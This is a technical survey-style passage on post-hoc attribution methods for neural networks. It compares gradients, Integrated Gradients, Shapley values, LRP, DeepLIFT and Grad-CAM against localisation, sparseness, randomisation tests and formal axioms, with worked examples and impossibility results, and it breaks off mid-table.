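# Localisation, sparseness, parameter sensitivity and axioms: conflicting requirements on post-hoc explanation methods

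## Explanation methods and the properties asked of them

Post-hoc explanation methods explain the output of a machine-learning model after training, without changing the model. Most of them produce an attribution map, which is a list of scores, one per input feature, that estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture, which is why many authors call them saliency maps. In a text model the features are words, and in a credit model they are table columns, such as income or age. Developers use the maps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to predict a disease. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had this medical use in mind when they proposed one of the best-known methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

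Researchers agree much less about what makes a map good, because they have no correct map to compare it with. They want the scores to fall on the relevant object, to single out few features, and to change when the model's parameters are randomised. They also want the method behind the map to obey formal axioms. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 400 measures of explanation quality from 362 publications and sorts them into 41 groups.

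### Why there is no answer key

"The correct map" can mean a map of the features that determine the true label in the world or a map of the features that influence the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the two. A post-hoc explanation concerns the influence on the output, even where the model has learned a spurious correlation. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations, give the example of a model that uses only the first of two highly correlated features. After retraining, it uses only the second. Accurate maps of the two models contradict each other, and a reader who expects a map to describe the data will wrongly blame the method.

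Human annotations only provide information about the world. Many image datasets include boxes or masks around the objects, but, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, these mark where a target is, and the model may rely on evidence elsewhere. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's method gave high scores to pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. This could be an error or an accurate account of a network that has learned where such butterflies sit.

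Removing a feature and measuring the change in output can test the feature's importance, but a pixel in a photograph has to be replaced with something. The output may then fall simply because the network never saw such an odd picture in training. Synthetic data avoid this problem. The FunnyBirds dataset, by Hesse and colleagues, consists of computer-generated birds assembled from parts, so an experimenter can delete the wings without leaving a hole in the image. The true importance of the wings is then the output with them minus the output without them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied this design to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

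Even this ground truth depends on a convention, as a two-feature example shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1), where the output is 1. Measured from a starting point of (0,0), a natural division is one half to each feature. Measured from (1,0), only the second feature has changed, so it gets everything. The deletion rule used for the synthetic birds gives each feature an importance of 1, because removing either one drops the output to 0, and the two importances add up to twice the output. All three calculations are correct. Although the model's formula is fully known, the correct map is undetermined until someone decides what to compare the input with and how to share out a joint effect. Better access to real networks would therefore not be enough to establish the correct map for them.

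In practice, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Inspecting the maps more closely does not help much, because a strange map can come from a flawed method or a flawed model. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty method, and judging a map by its visual plausibility leads to the right conclusion in only one of them.

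### How the common methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel's value changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justified it by starting from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The resulting maps look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) conceded that nobody can tell in advance whether the noise is an artefact or accurately reflects a network that depends on scattered pixels.

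Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. In a weighted sum, weight times value is the amount a feature adds to the total, so the product measures the feature's contribution, while the gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. But a pixel with value zero always scores zero, so if black is coded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background never marks the ball.

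Both methods use the gradient at the input only, and the function may have levelled off by then. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1 the output rises by about 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this by adding up the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of features, commonly a black image. The score of feature i is

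IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For the function that levels off, the score is the full 0.993.

SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise in gradient maps. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with added noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad can also be combined with other gradient-based methods.

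*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated. Most image networks pass each unit's value through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, passes no gradient through units that the ReLU has set to zero. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient value on the way back, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. This produces a sharp picture of positive influences, but later experiments found that some of these pictures change little when the model's weights are randomised.

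Grad-CAM works inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of activations that respond to a pattern in the image. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, keeps only the positive values, and enlarges the resulting smooth, low-resolution heatmap to the size of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues object to the averaging because it treats a channel as equally relevant everywhere in the image. A small tumour produces gradient in a narrow spot, and averaging dilutes it with the background.

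Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides the score it receives among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input (activation times connection weight). The total therefore stays the same at every layer. Variants change the proportions, for example to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

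Shapley-value methods come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the output is the payoff. One adds the features in some order, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs an evaluation for every subset of features, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 of them, so practical versions sample. They also need a rule for what the model receives in place of a feature that has not yet arrived. Expected Gradients borrows from this family and from Integrated Gradients: it draws many baselines x′ from the training data, draws α at random between 0 and 1, and averages the product

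(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over all the draws. No single reference image then decides the result.

Occlusion is the most direct method. It replaces a patch of the image with a neutral value, records how far the output falls, and repeats this across the image. It needs no access to the model's internals. In game-theoretic terms, it measures what the patch contributes when added after every other feature, and ignores orders in which the patch is added earlier.

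### The properties and the evidence for them

Sparseness is the concentration of a map's total score on few features. Computing it requires only the map, not the model. It is desirable because people struggle with too much information, and Dembinsky and colleagues accordingly class it as an aid to interpretation. A sparse map can still concentrate on the wrong features, and the calculation would not reveal that.

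Localisation is the degree to which the scores fall inside a region that people have marked as relevant, such as a bounding box or an exact mask of the object. It is measured by comparing the map with a reference that comes from neither the map nor the model. Comparison with annotated or synthetic reference data is the most popular approach in the field, with 119 references in Dembinsky and colleagues' review. They warn that human annotations tend to measure plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person expects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe how localisation can be a misleading measure of faithfulness, because a faithful map localises badly when the model uses the background, and an unfaithful map can highlight an object that the model barely used.

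Faithfulness is how well the map agrees with what the model uses. Testing it requires intervening on the input, typically by deleting the highest-scoring features and checking that the output falls faster than it would after random deletions. All the difficulties of replacing pixels apply to this test. Robustness is how stable the map is when the input changes slightly and the output stays roughly the same. Testing it also requires changing the input, but the experimenter compares the maps from before and after the change.

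In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing sensitivity to parameter randomisation by replacing some or all of a model's trained weights with random numbers, explaining the same input again and comparing the two maps. The maps should differ, because a network with random weights has lost what it learned. Robustness, which is easy to confuse with this property, instead requires a map to stay nearly the same when the image changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey regard passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, which seems right, because a map could change with the weights in ways unrelated to importance.

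An axiom is a formal condition that a method must meet for every model and input in a stated class. Completeness, for example, requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. Showing that a method satisfies an axiom requires a mathematical proof. Tests on images cannot establish this, although a single counterexample can refute it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of unnatural altered images, a faulty model and a faulty method. A proof avoids this problem, but it cannot establish whether the axiom is worth requiring.

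The Quantus toolkit (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) sorts its metrics into six categories, and many later benchmarks use its vocabulary. In Quantus, "complexity" means the opposite of sparseness, so a low value is good. The "randomisation" category covers tests that scramble either the training labels or the weights.

| Quantus category | Metrics in the 2023 paper | Better value | Evidence |
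|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | higher | change the input, observe the output |
| Robustness | 4 | lower | change the input, compare the maps |
| Localisation | 6 | higher | compare the map with a marked region |
| Complexity | 3 | lower | the map alone |
| Randomisation | 2 | higher | change the model or its training labels, compare the maps |
| Axiomatic | 3 | higher | proof for a method, calculation for a single map |

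This arrangement is convenient but a little misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that faithfulness, robustness and complexity are qualities an explanation can have, while the other three categories group metrics by how they work. They treat a randomisation test as further evidence about faithfulness. So a method that scores well on localisation and poorly on randomisation may have done well on a weak test and failed a more direct one, rather than traded one quality for another. Quantus' own guidelines also caution that a metric may not measure the quality its name suggests, and that no single metric is enough.

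### A model with six pixels

A very small model makes it possible to work through these properties by hand. It reads an image of six pixels and computes

f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 3x₅

The input has every pixel at 1 and gives an output of 10. The baseline has every pixel at 0 and gives an output of 0. An annotator has marked pixels 1 and 2 as the object. The model uses both of these and background pixels 3 and 5, but not pixels 4 and 6.

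| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the marked object | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weight in the model | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Map A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Map B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Map A is produced by Integrated Gradients. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the integral for each pixel is its weight. Each pixel has changed by 1 from the baseline, so its attribution also equals its weight. Map B assigns the whole output to the pixel with the largest contribution. Map C is an outline of the object, which a program could draw from the annotation without running the model.

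The plain gradient, gradient times input, occlusion of one pixel at a time with zeros, and Shapley values with absent pixels set to zero also return map A here. The disagreements over x₁x₂ came from the joint effect of two features, which a weighted sum like this model does not have. The baseline still matters. Expected Gradients, with training images whose pixels average one half, would return half of each score in map A. But once the black image is fixed as the baseline, this model comes about as close to having a correct map as any model can.

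## Proofs about single methods: the axioms of Integrated Gradients

The formula of the six-pixel model shows each pixel's contribution directly, but a network with millions of weights is too complex to read this way. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed conditions that any reasonable attribution method should meet, then looked for a method that meets them. Several of the conditions come from cost sharing, the study in economics of how to divide the cost of a joint project among its users.

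### The six axioms

Let Aᵢ(f, x, x′) be the score a method gives to feature i when it explains model f at input x, relative to baseline x′.

- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity (b), or dummy: if f does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ = 0.
- Implementation invariance: if f and g give the same output for every input, then A(f, x, x′) = A(g, x, x′), however different the two networks are inside.
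- Linearity: A(af + bg, x, x′) = a·A(f, x, x′) + b·A(g, x, x′) for any numbers a and b.
- Completeness: the scores Aᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ.

The plain gradient fails Sensitivity (a). One example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at the baseline and 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 at the input. Since changing the only feature changes the output, the axiom requires that feature to have a nonzero score. But f is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, which averages to ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

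Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Guided backpropagation still gives x₂ a score of zero at every input, because it discards the negative gradient arriving at ReLU(x₂).

### Why the scores add up

Completeness for Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) be the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x, and let g(α) = f(γ(α)) be the model's output there.

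1. At the two ends, g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. Moving along the line changes feature i at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ.
3. By the fundamental theorem, f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.
4. Putting step 2 into step 3 and integrating term by term gives f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ dα, which is the sum of the scores IGᵢ.

Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because gradients depend only on the function, and linearity, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. A feature that the function ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Interchangeable features with equal starting and end values stay equal along the whole line, so their derivatives are equal and they receive equal attributions. When only one feature differs from the baseline,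 the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, so by completeness that feature receives the entire difference in output.

The 2017 proof of completeness assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not enough. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its gradients integrate to 0 instead of 1. The proof also fails for a more ordinary function, max(x₁, x₂), which has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, and the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) consists entirely of such points. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two conditions. The output of f must change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, which is true of common networks, and f must be differentiable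 at almost every point of the path.

In software, completeness holds only approximately, because a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed up to 1,000 steps. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output and add steps if the two are not close.

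### What completeness decides in the six-pixel model

Completeness constrains only the sum of a map's attributions. The model's output rises by 10 from the black baseline to the input, so maps A and B, which both sum to 10, pass. Map C sums to 2 and fails. Multiplying map C by 5 would make it pass, but it would still be an outline of the object, and only its total would depend on the model.

Together, the axioms select map A over map B. The model is a sum of four one-pixel functions, 4x₁, 2x₂, x₃ and 3x₅. For 2x₂, dummy requires zero attribution for every pixel except the second, so by completeness pixel 2 receives the full 2. The same reasoning applies to the other three functions, and by linearity the four maps add up to map A. A rule that always gives everything to the largest contributor, as in map B, satisfies completeness and both forms of sensitivity here. Only linearity excludes this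 rule, and with it the sparsest possible map for this model.

### Two networks that compute the same function

LRP and DeepLIFT both pass credit back through the network layer by layer, so the contents of the layers can affect the result. DeepLIFT records the value of each unit at a reference input and at the actual input. It then passes credit back using the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. Because this ratio covers a large step, it avoids the problem gradients have where the function is flat. By the chain rule, multiplying slopes through any intermediate layers always gives the slope of the whole function. But the chain rule does not hold in general for DeepLIFT's ratios once units combine several inputs.

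Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that shows this:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. The output is 1 at the input (3,1) and 0 at the reference (0,0). In f, the inner expression rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 and returns 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner expression and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unscaled. It returns 2, the rise in ReLU(x₁ − 1), and −1. Integrated Gradients returns 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

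Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different maps, but whether it does depends on the propagation rule. Sarpong and Commey note that one common rule reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added inside a unit), and gradient times input is implementation invariant.

The argument for implementation invariance is that networks have more parameters than they need, so two training runs can end with different weights but the same function. If their maps differed, the difference would not reflect how the models behave. But someone who wants to know how a particular network does its calculation might want to see that difference. The axiom does not conflict with the parameter randomisation test, because redrawing the weights at random changes the function.

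### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Many methods other than Integrated Gradients satisfy most of these axioms. A path method replaces the straight line with another route γ from baseline to input and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

The derivation of completeness works for every such route, so changing the route changes only how the total is divided between the inputs. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ between (0,0) and (1,1). If the route is drawn in the unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under it and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each input one half. A route along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives everything to x₂.

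Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims to single out the straight-line path, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They conceded that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms.

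The claim about path methods comes from a 2004 theorem on cost sharing by Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman considered costs that never fall when someone demands more, and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so scores must be allowed to be negative, and paths that double back then satisfy the axioms too. For x₁x₂ again, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,0), one such path goes via (0,1) and (1,1). The middle leg raises x₁ while x₂ is 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1. The last leg lowers x₂ while x₁ is 1, which gives x₂ a score of −1. The scores sum to 0, as they should, but x₂ has a score of −1 even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

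They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods, which use paths where no feature reverses direction. This family is still large and includes Shapley values.

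The claim about symmetry has a simpler flaw. The axiom constrains a route only when two features equal each other in the baseline and also in the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed a route with a bend proportional to (x₁ − x₂)² + (x′₁ − x′₂)². The bend is zero in exactly the cases that the axiom covers, and the route can curve freely in all others. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

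Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires scores to stay the same when, for example, someone converts a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, and symmetry rules out every shape except a straight line. They also give three other sets of conditions that uniquely identify Integrated Gradients.

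| Conditions | Integrated Gradients is unique among |
|---|---|
| symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | methods that use a single monotone path |
| linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | all methods with a baseline |
| linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | all methods with a baseline, for very smooth models (ReLU networks need one more condition) |
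| a fixed way to split products of powers, continuity under polynomial approximation | all methods with a baseline, for very smooth models |

Proportionality applies to models that depend only on the sum of the features, and requires scores proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this makes more sense for investors who pool their money. Symmetric monotonicity requires that a feature with a steeper effect everywhere get at least as high a score per unit of change. To motivate dividing credit according to the features' exponents, they consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2,2) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half, a split they find naive. The equal split is less naive for someone asking which features are necessary for the output, since setting either one to zero makes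 the output zero.

So Integrated Gradients is unique in several senses, each of which depends on an axiom that a reasonable person could reject. The correction has been slow to spread, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the 2017 theorem for the claim that no other path method preserves symmetry for every function.

### The Shapley axioms

Shapley's own uniqueness theorem is better established. It applies to a game, defined as a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every group S of players. The theorem shows that only one way of dividing the full group's payoff satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to that payoff, players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the division is linear in v. These correspond closely to completeness, symmetry preservation, dummy and linearity.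 To apply the theorem to a model, though, one must first choose how to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different scores, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". Some versions give credit to features that the model does not use. Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, where both average 0. Let v(S) be the average output given the values of the features in S. At the input (1,1), v is 0 for the empty group and 1 for every other group, because x₂ determines x₁. Each feature therefore gets ½. These scores satisfy the dummy axiom for the game v, where x₂ is not a dummy, but violate it for the model, because f does not depend on x₂.

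Baseline Shapley sets absent features to their baseline values. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the axioms of Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. Both methods satisfy dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and symmetry, and each satisfies one axiom that the other does not. For Integrated Gradients, that axiom is proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1,3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, the same ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 19 and 45.

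Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its score. Integrated Gradients can violate this, for example on min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and x₁ at 1. When x₂ is ½, the output is ½ and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to x₂. When x₂ is 3, the output is 1, but Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to x₁, so the score of x₂ falls to zero. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ¼ in the first case and ½ in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed the case (1,3) in 2017 and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. That seems right, because Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limits the output, while the equal split reflects what happens when each feature is removed.

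### Changing the baseline

All the axioms treat the baseline as given, so a user can change the map by changing the baseline without violating any of them. Each row below is the correct Integrated Gradients map for the same input to the six-pixel model, but with a different baseline.

| Baseline | Scores of pixels 1 to 6 | Sum | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel 0 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 10 | 60% |
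| every pixel ½ | 2, 1, ½, 0, 1½, 0 | 5 | 60% |
| object 0, background 1 | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 100% |
| object 1, background 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 4 | 0% |

The third baseline in effect removes the object and keeps the scene. The map then lies entirely inside the marked region, although the model uses the background as much as before. A localisation score for Integrated Gradients therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

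Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. An output near zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of that alteration could then appear in the attribution map. Black images and pure noise both fit the advice but give different maps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any real word. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to the average image could reverse the sign of most attribution scores.

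Expected Gradients averages over many baselines, so it requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline image. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that adapted versions of the axioms still hold. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

### Do the axioms force similar maps?

The reasoning that led to map A has a more general version. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, begin with the fact that a smooth model equals a linear function plus a remainder R around any point x₀. Completeness, dummy and linearity leave no freedom about the linear part. Every method that satisfies all three therefore gives

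A(f, x, x′) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + A(R, x, x′)

where ∇f is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With x₀ = x and a black baseline, the first term is gradient times input. They prove that the size of the second term is at most L × d × M / 2. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives), and L measures how strongly the method's scores react to a change in the model's outputs. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive. Known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to behave like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that obeys them.

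The decomposition is correct, but the bound does not support such a strong conclusion. It grows with the number of pixels. To cover ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau smooth out the kinks, and M then increases without limit as the smoothing shrinks. Even for x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives 1 and 1 at the point (1,1), twice what Integrated Gradients gives. The bound also requires L to be finite, which it is not for Integrated Gradients. Adding the ripple ε sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε²) to a two-feature model changes its output by at most ε but shifts the scores at (1,1) by 1/ε and −1/ε, so the bound does not cover Integrated Gradients. Better evidence that common methods resemble gradient times input on deep ReLU networks comes from the earlier theoretical and experimental work that Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite.

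Their alternative keeps only linearity. They first choose scores for simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build every other model from these. One resulting method scores a feature by holding it at its value and averaging the output over all values of the other features. In the six-pixel model, with pixels ranging evenly from 0 to 1, pixel 1 then scores 7, and pixels 4 and 6 score 5 each. This ranks the pixels correctly, but a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the model ignores pixels 4 and 6.

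### Which methods satisfy which axioms

The excerpt below from Sarpong and Commey's table of methods and axioms covers the methods discussed so far. "Partly" means the axiom holds only for certain architectures, rules or variants, and a dash means it does not hold in general. Guided Integrated Gradients is a path method whose route adapts to the model's gradients to reduce noise.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity |
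|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | partly | – | yes |
| Gradient | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Gradient times input | partly | partly | yes | yes | – | yes |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
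| Guided backpropagation | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| LRP | yes | partly | partly | partly | – | yes |
| Grad-CAM | – | partly | partly | partly | – | yes |
| Occlusion | – | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |

The table is a good overview, but some entries are doubtful. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a proof that the method does preserve symmetry, because interchangeable features start out equal, have equal gradients whenever they are equal, and so move together. This argument looks sound under the 2017 definition, and a similar one works for the plain gradient. Another table in the same survey lists the standard DeepLIFT rule as implementation invariant, but the networks f and g above are a counterexample.

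Sarpong and Commey also credit Integrated Gradients with continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in the map. This requires a smooth model. For min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the map changes at a limited rate when the model's gradient does, but may not in networks with ReLU or max units. The axioms therefore do not guarantee robustness.

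### What the proofs leave open

None of the axioms concerns how concentrated a map is, whether it matches a marked region or how a reader uses it. If a model adds up all its pixels and every pixel is 1, the axioms force a score of 1 on each pixel, which makes the map completely flat. If the model depends on only one pixel, they assign the whole score to that pixel. In these examples the model determines how sparse the map is. The location of the scores depends on both the model and the baseline, and in tests on photographs Integrated Gradients localises poorly when computed at the input pixels.

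The 2017 paper's evidence that the maps are useful comes from individual cases. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. These are good discoveries, but the axioms did not predict them, and a method without any proofs might also have led to them.

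Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. In cost sharing, economists have proved that no method has every desirable property, and they think the same may be true of attribution. For example, completeness conflicts with weak dependence, which requires a map to stay the same while the input moves within a region where the network is linear.

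## Proofs that some properties cannot be combined

The conflict between completeness and weak dependence affects every possible attribution method. Researchers have proved several such impossibility results. They are easy to misread because each depends on exact definitions, and the same word can mean different things in different theorems.

### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved this conflict for piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks. Such a model divides the input space into regions. Within each region, the output is w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. Weak dependence allows the map to depend only on the w and b of the input's region. The plain gradient satisfies this because it equals w within each region.

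If completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output, it contradicts weak dependence. Moving the input within a region usually changes the output, so the sum of the scores must change too, but weak dependence requires the map to stay the same. In the six-pixel model, for example, when pixel 1 falls from 1 to ½, its Integrated Gradients score falls from 4 to 2.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved a stronger result by using a looser definition of completeness. They call a map complete if some fixed formula recovers the output from the map and the input together. Under this definition, the gradient of a model without a bias is complete, because multiplying each entry of the gradient by its input and adding the results gives the output.

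Even the looser version fails for networks with biases. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, while an attribution map has only D. Some pairs of different linear functions must therefore share a map, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5 share a gradient. Given the same map and input, the formula returns the same output for both functions, but two different linear functions cannot agree throughout a region. Comparing the input with a baseline does not help in general, because the baseline may lie in a region with a different bias. The exceptions are networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

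The counting step needs an assumption that the proof leaves out, such as that the map varies continuously with the weights. Without one, a map could in principle encode all D + 1 numbers, because two real numbers can be packed into one by interleaving their digits. Requiring continuity excludes little of use, since a map that encoded numbers this way would jump erratically whenever a weight changed slightly, and nobody could read it.

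Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with this function:

- f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both inputs are above 1
- f = 0 otherwise

If the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (t,t) with t above 1, the function follows the first rule along the straight line between them as far as (1,1), and the second rule after that. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 + 3(t − 1) and x₂ a score of 3 + (t − 1).

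| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
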